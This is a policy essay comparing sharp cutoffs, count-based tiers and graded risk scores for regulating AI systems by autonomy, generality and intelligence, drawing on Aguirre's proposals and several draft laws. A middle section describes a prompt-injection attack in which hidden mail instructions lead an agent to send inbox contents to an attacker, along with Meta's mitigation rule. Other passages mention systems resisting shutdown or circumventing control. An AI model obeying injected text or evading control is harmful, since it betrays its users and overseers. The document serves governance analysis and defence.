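# Sharp cutoffs and graded risk scores for AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence

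## The three properties and the rules proposed for them

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence need a way to sort systems, since a spelling checker doesn't need the same law as a program that could run a company by itself. Some laws sort systems by use. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans certain applications, places heavy duties on those it classes as high-risk, and places disclosure duties or none on the rest. Other rules sort by the amount of computation used to train a model, as a US executive order of 2023 did until it was withdrawn. Another approach sorts systems by how independently they act, how many kinds of task they can do, and how well they do them. Its supporters think the danger is greatest when all three are high.

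That idea can lead to two quite different laws. A legislature could set a threshold for each property and forbid only the systems that pass all three, a rule called a conjunctive cutoff. (A disjunctive cutoff applies as soon as a system passes any one of several thresholds.) Or the legislature could assume that risk rises with each property, give every system a graded score, and make the duties stricter as the score rises. Count-based tiers fall between these two approaches. A regulator sets a threshold for each property and bases a system's duties on how many thresholds it passes, from none to three.

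The idea first appeared as policy in February 2025, in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a short paper from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. A month later, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of the institute's founders, developed it at length in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The essay argues for closing the "gates" to autonomous, general, smarter-than-human AI and building controllable tools instead.

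People often define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI at "human level". In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre objects that humans differ enormously in what they can do, so there is no single human level. A machine may also be far better than people at arithmetic and worse at something else. He therefore reads AGI as Autonomous-General-Intelligence. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is competence at those tasks. Systems that are strong in all three make up the triple intersection, named for Aguirre's drawing of the properties as three overlapping circles. In early 2025 he thought only humans were in it.

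Aguirre argues that the combination matters more than any one property because a system that lacks one of the three is easier to control. A narrow system such as a chess program may surprise its makers with a move, but it can only play chess. A passive system supplies information to a user, who can decline to act on it. Aguirre says less about weak systems, but presumably people are still competent enough to notice and correct their mistakes. A system with all three properties gives its overseers none of these advantages. Its owner can also copy it and speed it up, which nobody can do with a person.

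This argument is about losing control of a machine, and it applies less well to deliberate misuse. A system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous in the wrong hands even if it does nothing else and never acts by itself. In a note to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre concedes that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules than its narrowness and passivity would suggest.

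Some researchers outside the institute have used the three properties. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda drawn up by scientists from universities, companies and governments, reproduces Aguirre's diagram with the comment that risks generally increase with high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and the 2026 revision keeps the passage. The agenda's examples include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is highly intelligent in one domain but neither autonomous nor general, and a robotic lawn mower, which is only autonomous. Both are easy to control. A future driverless car that drives better than any human would be autonomous and intelligent, but it would pose a negligible risk of loss of control because it is narrow. Systems with all three properties are the hardest to align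 or control.

That endorsement deserves moderate weight. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute helped to steer the document, so the agreement is not wholly independent, and the document is a research agenda that sets no thresholds and recommends no law. The passage also supports both kinds of law. A graded score looks natural if risk rises with each property, but a superhuman driving system that poses negligible risk because it lacks one property would favor a cutoff that applies only to systems with all three.

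### What counts as strong

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre gives each property a test, with examples on either side of the line.

| Property | Test for "strong" | Examples | Non-examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Performs, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight | Driverless vehicles and robots; financial trading bots | GPT-4; image classifiers |
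| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks outside its deliberate training, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4; MuZero | AlphaFold; driverless vehicles; image generators |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts on the tasks it does best and, if it is a general model, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold; MuZero; o3 | GPT-4; Siri |

GPT-4 is a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and o3 is a later OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. MuZero is a Google DeepMind program that learns to play board games and video games without being told the rules.

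The threshold for intelligence is fairly high because it requires expert performance. GPT-4 fails it, although Aguirre reports elsewhere in the essay that the model matched or beat typical people on bar exams and university entrance tests. The threshold for generality is less clear. MuZero counts as strongly general even though it learns each game in a separate round of training, which seems to conflict with a test about tasks outside a system's deliberate training. Yet a car that can handle every kind of traffic does not count as strongly general. None of the tests comes with a unit of measurement or a procedure, so they are closer to legal definitions than to something an inspector could apply.

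The autonomy test in the February paper covered only systems able to perform many-step tasks without much oversight. Aguirre's March version adds systems that someone can easily bring to that point. Language models are the obvious case, because a fairly simple program can turn a model into an agent by feeding its answers back to it and connecting it to tools. Under the February wording, a developer could sell the model alone, leave customers to add the program, and argue that the product has no strong autonomy. The March wording rules out that argument if the model works as an agent once the program is added. GPT-4's place among the non-examples therefore depends on how poorly it did as an agent, not on OpenAI having sold it as a chatbot.

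### A cap on computation

Aguirre proposes several types of rule because he wants sharp limits on what must never exist and more flexible institutions for everything else. The sharpest limit is on computation and applies regardless of the three properties.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers at a stated precision. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Developers use computation for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until it does its tasks well, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce output. Aguirre proposes that governments prohibit any system trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (a 1 followed by 27 zeros) and any system that runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The cap is a disjunctive cutoff, meaning that exceeding either limit is enough for a system to be prohibited.

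A cluster running at the maximum permitted speed would use up the training allowance in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. By Aguirre's rough conversion, that speed equals about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

When he chose the training limit, it was above the computation used to train any existing system. GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the limit. By mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computation, was that of xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the limit. Epoch AI also estimates that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means doubling in a little over five months.

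The rules for counting computation matter as much as the limit. Under the rules in the appendixes, a developer who fine-tunes an existing model adds the new computation to the old. In distillation, where a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, the computation used to train the large model counts towards the small model's total. Computation used for trial models that people inspect and throw away does not count.

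Aguirre acknowledges that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He accepts this because computation is measurable and only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, so a government could verify the limit through the supply chain and through locks built into the hardware. But the computation needed for a given capability can fall over time. He cites a study in which a given performance at image recognition needed 2.5 times less computation each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, a system that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take a tenth of that in about two and a half years, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to restrict the same level of capability. The cap also applies regardless of what a system does, so a program that only folds proteins would be illegal above 10²⁷ FLOP, just like the superintelligence that Aguirre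 has in mind.

### Strict liability for the triple intersection

Below the cap, the rules depend on the three properties. Aguirre wants legislation to classify building or operating a highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, which would make it subject to strict liability. A company under strict liability pays for the harm it causes even if nobody was careless. US law already applies this rule to transporting explosives and radioactive waste. Under Aguirre's proposal, liability would also be joint and several, so every company from developer to host would be answerable for the harm, and they would divide the cost among themselves. End users would be exempt. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

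A developer escapes all this through a safe harbour, a condition that, if met, returns the company to ordinary liability for fault. Keep the Future Human offers several:

- the system is weak, roughly below expert level at its intended tasks;
- it is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited scope;
- it is passive, with very little ability to act or to carry out complex multistep tasks without direct human involvement, even after modest modification;
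- its computation stays under a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps;
- its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

To claim one, the developer prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system's risk is acceptably low. A government agency or an accredited auditor must then approve it. The computation threshold requires only credible estimates.

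Imposing strict liability on systems with all three properties is logically equivalent to exempting any system that lacks one, since both set a conjunctive cutoff. The practical difference is the burden of proof, because the developer has to show that a property is missing and an authority does not have to show that all three are present. The wording also leaves a gap between "passive", which means very limited in the ability to act, and "strong autonomy", which means many-step work without significant oversight. An agent that manages five or six steps and then needs a person's help is hardly passive, but it may not be strongly autonomous. Aguirre leaves such cases to future standards and the courts.

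He does not expect liability to be enough on its own. Its advantage is speed, because legislatures can clarify who pays for harm without waiting for detailed technical standards. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. Once regulation exists, complying with it could become the safe harbour.

### Five tiers of duties

He proposes regulating AI systems in five risk tiers, RT-0 to RT-4. The first four depend on how many of the three properties a system has, and the top tier is defined by the compute cap. The Future of Life Institute's February paper had already set out the same tiers, with the same triggers and the same duties before training, but the duties before deployment changed between February and March.

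| Tier | Trigger | Before training (both versions) | Before deployment, February 2025 | Before deployment, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three | None | None | None |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | None | Safety audits by national authorities, with attempts to make the system misbehave | Depending on risk and use, possibly an approved safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved quantitative assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level | Approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, plus independent audits |
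| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | Certified formal verification that the system meets its specifications | Safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus required specifications |
| RT-4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of inference | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms | Prohibited on the same terms |

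The Future of Life Institute illustrates the count with systems of the time. AlphaFold scores one because it is intelligent but neither autonomous nor general. GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, also scores one, for generality, because it could attempt almost anything but did little of it reliably. The o3 model scores two because it was both general and intelligent.

The consequential change is at RT-3. The February paper required formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. The proof had to show, among other things, that the system would never resist being switched off. Nobody could supply such a proof at the time, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concluded in mid-2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. A requirement that no developer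 can meet is in effect a ban until the science advances. The March version instead requires a safety case that guarantees bounded risk, along with cybersecurity, controllability, a kill switch that nobody can remove, robustness against malicious use and, newly, alignment with human values. These conditions are severe, but a developer could try to meet them without a mathematical proof.

The rules for RT-1 also became lighter. The February rules would have required an audit for every system with one strong property, including trading bots, driverless cars and AlphaFold. Under the March rules, whether such a system needs an audit depends on the risk.

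Under Aguirre's scheme, a company may train a system in the triple intersection, meaning one that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, if a national authority approves its plan in advance. It may release the system if the safety case holds up. Only RT-4 systems are banned. The March table applies RT-4 to any model that "also" exceeds the compute limits, which could mean any model or only one already in RT-3. The essay's main text suggests the broader reading, since it sets the limits for every AI system.

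Other passages sound more like a ban. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre writes that the gate must remain closed to full AGI and superintelligence at the triple intersection. Comparing the definitions removes part of the tension. By "full" AGI he means a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no individual human can do. "Strong" intelligence in the tier table only requires expert-level work across a broad range, so a system could reach RT-3 well before it was full AGI. Still, the table labels RT-3 systems "AGI", and a reader who took the language of gates literally would conclude that the triple intersection should be banned outright, with no safety case ever sufficient for approval.

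### Six example systems

A ban, a ladder of tiers and a score are easier to compare when applied to the same systems. Aguirre treats types of AI as points along continuous spectra, so suppose that a regulator could measure each property from 0 to 1. Every system is then a point in a cube whose three edges are autonomy, generality and intelligence. If "strong" means 0.8 or more, the triple intersection is a smaller cube, 0.2 on each side, in the corner where all three properties are highest.

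The six systems below are inventions, and so are their scores. All of them stay under the compute cap.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Strong properties | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein predictor | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1 | RT-1 |
| Driverless car | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1 | RT-1 |
| Passive expert adviser | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2 | RT-2 |
| Near-miss agent | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | RT-0 |
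| Just-over agent | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 3 | RT-3 |
| Held-back agent | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | RT-2 |

The three properties were meant to distinguish systems like the protein predictor, the driverless car and the passive expert adviser, and the tiers treat these much as one would expect. The car drives competently but not like an expert, so autonomy is its only strong property. The three agents were chosen to expose problems with the cutoffs. The near-miss agent and the just-over agent differ by 0.03 on each scale, a gap no user would be likely to notice, yet the near-miss agent has no duties and the just-over agent needs a national authority's permission before training starts. The held-back agent has the highest possible generality and intelligence but misses the autonomy cutoff by 0.01. It shares a tier with the adviser, which is far below that cutoff. A graded score would instead rank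 the six systems, in a different order for each formula.

Scores to two decimal places imply more precision than current measurement supports, especially for autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy. The paper proposes five levels, adapted from the scale that engineers use for driving automation. A system at the lowest level can carry out a single automated task, and one at the highest performs all tasks without oversight or control. The highest level therefore requires breadth as well as freedom from oversight. A car that drives anywhere without help performs one kind of task, so it could hardly reach that level, however little supervision it needed. The driverless car's score of 0.90 makes sense only if autonomy means freedom from oversight alone.

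Real systems also might not spread through the whole cube. In Keep the Future Human's *At the threshold*, Aguirre lists the abilities that AI still lacked in early 2025 and assigns them to the properties: memory and abstraction to intelligence, planning and self-direction to autonomy, and flexible problem-solving to generality. He remarks that progress on one usually comes with progress on the others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, describes two views. Morris and colleagues, who proposed a set of AGI levels in 2023, tie higher autonomy to advancing general capability, while other researchers argue that a designer can set autonomy independently of capability. If the properties mostly rise together, systems will move up the diagonal of the cube, and regulators will meet many near-miss and just-over agents. If designers can choose a system's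 autonomy freely, the held-back agent is easy to build.

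## How a ban on the triple intersection works

A ban on the triple intersection is the simplest law that the three properties allow. Write A, G and I for a system's scores on autonomy, generality and intelligence, and keep 0.8 as the threshold for each. The law prohibits a system if and only if

A ≥ 0.8 and G ≥ 0.8 and I ≥ 0.8.

Unlike Aguirre's RT-3, the ban leaves a company no way to apply for approval.

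A system is legal if any one of its three scores is below the cutoff, so only the lowest score matters. The held-back agent and the passive expert adviser are legal because their autonomy scores are too low, and the near-miss agent is below the cutoff on all three scores. Of the six example systems, only the just-over agent is banned.

The prohibited corner has a volume of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8% of the cube. Rules that require a system to meet just one or two of the same thresholds cover far more of the cube.

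| A system must be strong in | Share of the cube | Example systems covered |
|---|---|---|
| At least one property | 48.8% | All except the near-miss agent |
| At least two properties | 10.4% | Passive expert adviser, just-over agent, held-back agent |
| All three properties | 0.8% | Just-over agent |

These percentages describe possible scores, not systems on the market. If systems were spread evenly through the cube, the ban would cover one in 125. If the three scores always rose together and systems were spread evenly along the diagonal, it would cover one in five. The share covered also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.7 the ban would cover 2.7% of the cube, and at 0.9 only 0.1%.

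### Why a legislature might want a single line

The ban does not affect most developers, and this is often easy to establish. An inspector can stop at the first property that is clearly weak. The driverless car scores 0.20 for generality, so the inspector does not need to determine how autonomous or competent it is. Only systems that at least come close to the cutoff on every property need a full examination.

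Requiring several conditions at once also helps keep AI laws from covering too much, which is a common fault. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), by the legal researcher Jonas Schuett, sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover cases that need no regulation or miss cases that do, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. A definition based on a single capability usually covers too much. Schuett notes that industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects but pose very different risks. He recommends combining several elements, as in a law on facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built with a particular training method. However, each extra element gives a dangerous system another way to fall outside the definition.

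Schuett, however, expects any legal definition of generality to be too vague. He suggests that lawmakers instead target more specific abilities that could lead to general AI, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly. If he is right, the ban clearly exempts the driverless car, which is narrow by any definition, but developers will lack a clear answer where they most need one, for systems that score high on autonomy and intelligence and whose generality is disputed.

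The wider argument for a precise line comes from the economics of law. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The content of a rule is set before anyone acts, while a court or agency decides the content of a standard when it judges the act afterwards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares their costs. A rule typically costs more to create, because somebody has to work out its content in advance. A standard costs more to use, both for the person who must guess what it requires and for the adjudicator who must apply it. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out what it requires.

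Writing a rule costs money once, but the rule saves money every time it is used, so rules save the most when they govern common conduct. Few companies can build an AI system near the triple intersection, so a rule there would save little on legal advice. The better argument for a rule here is that it is set in advance. A standard whose meaning is settled only after the act is of little use if the act is releasing a system that nobody can recall. A developer can also plan a training run around a published number more easily than around a future judgment.

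But this argument favours precision, and a ban on the triple intersection may not be precise. If the ban uses the term "highly autonomous" without specifying a test, it is a standard, even if it looks like a cutoff. A graded score with a published formula is a rule in Kaplow's sense, because developers can work out their duties in advance. Kaplow treats a law's simplicity as separate from whether its content is set before or after people act. The ban is simpler than a graded score, since it has one cutoff and one consequence.

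A simple rule matters more between countries than within one. Governments negotiating a treaty can agree to ban a kind of system more easily than they can agree on a formula and a schedule of duties, and a yes-or-no rule makes an accusation of cheating easier to state. Checking compliance is harder. Inspectors can verify computation by counting chips, but they have no agreed unit for autonomy, and a foreign government may not let them near the model. The case for a sharp cutoff is therefore stronger for Aguirre's compute cap than for a ban defined by the three properties, at least until states agree on common tests.

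### The AND gate behind the ban

Banning only systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence makes sense if harm requires all three. Safety engineers draw such assumptions as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an event they want to prevent and branches down to its causes. Gates where the branches meet show how the causes combine. An event above an OR gate needs only one of the causes below it, while an event above an AND gate needs all of them. Fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, so it sits above an AND gate with three inputs, and removing any one of them prevents it.

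An AND gate can make an event very unlikely. If three causes are independent and each has a one in ten chance of being present, the chance of all three is one in a thousand. But if the causes always occur together, the chance stays at one in ten, and the second and third conditions offer no protection. The same uncertainty about whether the causes occur together affects the volume of the ban. If progress in AI raises autonomy, generality and intelligence together, needing all three is much less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

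The fault tree behind the ban has loss of control as its top event and autonomy, generality and intelligence as its inputs. It leaves out misuse, in which a person directs the system, so it needs no autonomy. A fuller tree would have catastrophe at the top and an OR gate below it, with separate branches for loss of control and misuse, and the ban would block only the loss-of-control branch.

An AND gate takes inputs that are either present or absent, but autonomy comes in degrees. A system that scores 0.79 is only slightly less autonomous than one that scores 0.81. The gate would be right to separate the two only if danger dropped sharply between those scores, and Aguirre's treatment of the properties as continuous spectra gives no reason to expect that. The ban therefore has to rest on the weaker claim that danger is concentrated near the corner where all three scores are high, and that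 a line around that corner is worth having even if its exact position is arbitrary.

### A working example from computer security

Computer security has a rule of the same form. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Filters have a poor record against this attack. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes a test of 12 published defences by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. When attackers could adapt to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Human attackers in a contest with 500 participants beat all 12.

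Since filters could not stop the attack, Meta's security team looked for a way to limit its consequences. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tells developers that, until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
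- [C] it can change state (alter files, settings or accounts, for example) or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with an invented assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message contains hidden instructions to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack works because the bot reads mail from strangers, can see the inbox and can send messages. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the attack. The developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, so the instructions never reach it, or run it in a test environment with nothing valuable to steal. The developer could also let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

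Other agents can give up different properties. A travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's details keeps A and B, so a person confirms each booking. A research assistant keeps A and C and browses in a sandbox, an isolated environment without the user's logged-in accounts. A coding agent with access to a company's production systems keeps B and C and reads only material from approved authors. An agent may also change its pair during a session. It could browse the web first, then permanently switch off its external communication before opening internal files.

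Some tasks need all three properties at once. Meta allows an agent to perform them only under supervision, through human approval or some other reliable check. The rule therefore prohibits a combination of four conditions, the three properties plus unsupervised operation. Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it. It also expects demand for agents that run in the background, where waiting for a person is impractical.

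The format is older than AI agents. Since 2019, as Willison notes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome, have told programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta also drew on Willison's "lethal trifecta", the idea that an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally is open to data theft. Willison welcomed Meta's version because it added changes of state, and so covered attacks that do damage without stealing anything.

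Meta's diagram showed three overlapping circles and labelled every overlap of two as "safe", including A with C, an agent that reads hostile text and can act on the world. Willison then objected that such an agent can do harm without access to private systems or sensitive data. He also saw that an exception for this pair would spoil the simplicity that made the rule attractive.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, not just to private ones. An agent without B, such as one in a tight sandbox, can still change things, but nothing that matters to its user's security. He saves the AND gate by widening one of its inputs. If B includes everything an attacker could seriously damage, an agent without B is close to harmless by definition. The difficulty is then deciding which systems belong in B, and a developer who gets that wrong will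 believe that an unsafe agent is safe.

Meta then changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk" but kept the rule, which Willison still judged the best practical advice available while no defence was dependable. With the new label, Meta conceded that risk remains after one condition is removed. A line drawn at three properties can be useful in the same way, as long as nobody treats everything below it as approved. Aguirre's concession about expert virology systems and Willison's objection both arose because a combination on the permitted side of the line turned out to be dangerous. The remedy in each case was either an exception or a broader definition.

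Meta's rule also has the advantage over a ban on the triple intersection that its inputs are nearly always either present or absent, as an AND gate assumes. For example, a developer can disconnect an agent from the inbox, which leaves it with no access at all. Generality and intelligence are features of the trained model, so developers can't disconnect them for a session, and reducing them usually makes the product worse. Autonomy is the closest of the three to a switch, since the surrounding software can require a person's approval, but anyone who has the model can write software that doesn't.

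### Joined conditions in legal definitions

Adding a condition to a definition can shrink the category but never enlarge it. If every condition had a threshold of 0.8 on its own scale, five conditions would leave 0.2⁵, or 0.032%, of the possible combinations. In practice, conditions differ in how much they exclude. Some exclude almost nothing because every relevant system meets them, and others leave the category empty because a developer can avoid meeting them without giving anything up. Three drafts from recent years show both effects.

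The Future of Life Institute returned to liability in July 2026 with a model bill for US states. Alex Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes that their models cause. It bans nothing. Its scope depends on three joined conditions:

- the model can perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language, reasoning, analysis or planning;
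- the model has capabilities sufficient to cause catastrophic harm, which includes 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to 500 people, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage;
- the developer has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure in square brackets that each state could change.

The first condition excludes very little. It rules out protein predictors and driverless cars but no chatbots, because any modern language model handles both language and reasoning. The bill also exempts models that do a single well-defined task. However, it attaches this exemption to the term "high-capability AI model", which it never defines, instead of to "frontier AI model", the term on which liability depends.

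The second condition would be close to unworkable in a ban, which has to identify its targets before any harm occurs. Applying it that early requires a forecast of what a model could do. The condition is much easier to apply in a liability lawsuit, because the catastrophe has already happened, and if the model caused it, then the model was capable of causing it.

The third condition applies to the developer, not the model. A company that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP remains covered when it releases a smaller model that meets the other two conditions. This threshold is a tenth of Aguirre's proposed cap on training compute, which is consistent with his computation safe harbour.

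The list does not include autonomy. Tsalidis gives the reason in the bill's purposes, one of which is to give victims a remedy without requiring them to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. A claimant must establish every condition in a definition, and autonomy would be expensive to litigate after a disaster. Another clause prevents a developer from defending itself on the grounds that the model acted autonomously. Aguirre's own liability proposal kept autonomy in the definition but put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the ARCH Act, the passive expert adviser and the near-miss and held-back agents could all count as frontier models if their developers passed the compute test and the models had the capacity for catastrophe. The drawback of this breadth is that the law does not single out the systems that Aguirre thinks are hardest to control.

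A federal bill comes closer to the triple intersection in its definition of artificial superintelligence. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in September 2025. Its definition covers AI that has three characteristics, or that someone can easily modify to have them. The AI can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains, and it could have the capacity to change its own functions in ways that might plausibly circumvent human control.

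The first characteristic is autonomy, and the second combines generality with intelligence. The third goes beyond Aguirre's definition and, read strictly, could exclude a system that is strong in all three of his properties but cannot alter itself. The drafters softened this condition by requiring only that a system "potentially exhibit the capacity" and that the loss of control be plausible, so a capable coding agent with access to its own software might qualify. This wording keeps the category from being empty but makes its boundary uncertain. The definition is structured like a rule, since a system must meet every condition, but applying those conditions takes the kind of judgment a standard requires.

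Little would go wrong if no system met the US Senate bill's definition of superintelligence, because no developer's duties depend on it. The duties apply to developers of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is a measurable condition. These developers must take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. The definition of superintelligence, which joins several conditions, only guides the programme's studies and the policy options it prepares for Congress, which may include nationalisation.

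In the United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, China has gone furthest in tying a ban to several conditions at once. In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Elsa Kania (2018), an analyst of the Chinese military, reports five traits that a Chinese position paper gave as characteristic of such weapons: they are lethal, they operate without human intervention or control for the whole of their task, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. Four years later, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used almost the same five traits to define "unacceptable" systems, and China suggested that states could negotiate a ban on weapons with all five. States would regulate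 the remaining weapons in tiers according to their own circumstances.

It is hard to think of a weapon that the ban would affect. A weapon with an off switch escapes it, and armies have their own reasons to want off switches. Kania observed that a highly autonomous weapon would fall outside the definition if it had even limited human involvement and could distinguish legitimate targets. The fourth trait narrows the ban further, to weapons that cannot comply with the principle of distinction between soldiers and civilians, which international humanitarian law already imposes. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako similarly calls the resulting line "remarkably narrow". He notes that China kept it through the 2025 talks and is developing many of the capabilities that it leaves out. Whether the ban was deliberately made this narrow is a matter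 of inference, but it would suit a state that wanted credit for supporting a ban without limiting its own programme.

A draft from the same UN talks combines its conditions better. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), on which the expert group has reached only provisional agreement, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. A manufacturer can take a weapon out of this category only by returning one of the three steps to a person, which is largely what advocates of human control ask for. Under the Chinese list, a manufacturer could instead add an off switch and still let the weapon choose whom to kill.

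A company can likewise leave the triple intersection by making its agent passive, which removes much of the danger that Aguirre describes, or by lowering the agent's autonomy from 0.81 to 0.79, which leaves the danger almost unchanged.

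## How a graded score is built

Under a graded score, lowering an agent's autonomy from 0.81 to 0.79 reduces its score and its duties slightly, but the law still applies to it. A regulator has to choose a scale for each property, make the scales comparable, set weights, choose a formula for combining the scores, and attach duties to the result. Any of these choices can change which systems face the strictest duties.

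### Scales for the three properties

Most published scales for autonomy depend on how closely people supervise a system. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for managing the risks of AI agents, uses levels from 1 to 5. At level 1 a person approves every action. At level 2 the action goes ahead after a timeout unless a person steps in. At level 3 somebody reads the logs once a day, and at level 5 nobody reviews individual actions.

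*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) numbers its levels from 0 to 4 and focuses more on what the system can do. A system at level 0 only answers prompts. At higher levels, it uses tools with a person's confirmation, then carries out plans with human checkpoints, then works for long periods with delegated authority. At level 4, it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment.

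Levels like these rank systems, but the steps between them need not be equal. The step up to Toh and Jain's level 4 may well matter more than all the earlier steps combined.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) instead proposes counting how many actions in a row an agent may take without human involvement. If regulators know that runs of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, they can allow runs of T. A count has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one agent's runs are twice as long as another's. The measure's weakness is that it depends on how an action is defined, which could be as a keystroke or a bank transfer. A developer who bundles ten operations into one command lowers the count without changing what the agent does.

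*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to measure generality and intelligence. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, awards up to ten points for each, and adds the points to give a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27%, and its 2025 model GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

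Versatility is close to generality and proficiency is close to intelligence, so this score mixes two of the three properties. To separate them, a regulator could define a system's generality as the share of abilities in which it earns at least half the points, and its intelligence as its average score on those abilities. GPT-5 reaches that threshold in five of the ten abilities and averages 84% on them, so it would score 0.50 for generality and 0.84 for intelligence. With a higher threshold, the same model would score lower on generality and higher on intelligence.

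### Making the scales comparable

*Recursive Governance* also rates an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10. Adding that rating directly to the autonomy level would let impact contribute up to ten points and autonomy only five, a weighting nobody chose. Scores therefore need a common range before being combined. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written for people who build indexes of countries, describes the usual rescaling methods and what information each one loses.

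| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Replaces each value with its place in the order | Loses the distances between systems |
| Standardisation | Measures distance from the average, in standard deviations | Gives extreme values a larger effect |
| Min-max | Sets the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1 | One outlier can distort every other score |
| Distance to a reference | Compares each value with a fixed target or a leader | A leader may itself be an unreliable outlier |
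| Categories | Sorts values into bands | Discards differences within a band |

Suppose four agents can work unsupervised for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 actions. Min-max scaling gives them autonomy scores of 0, 0.009, 0.099 and 1, so the first three all appear to have little autonomy. If the regulator first takes logarithms, which turn every tenfold increase into an equal step, the scores become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Both methods are legitimate, but they lead to very different laws for an agent that can take 1,000 actions alone.

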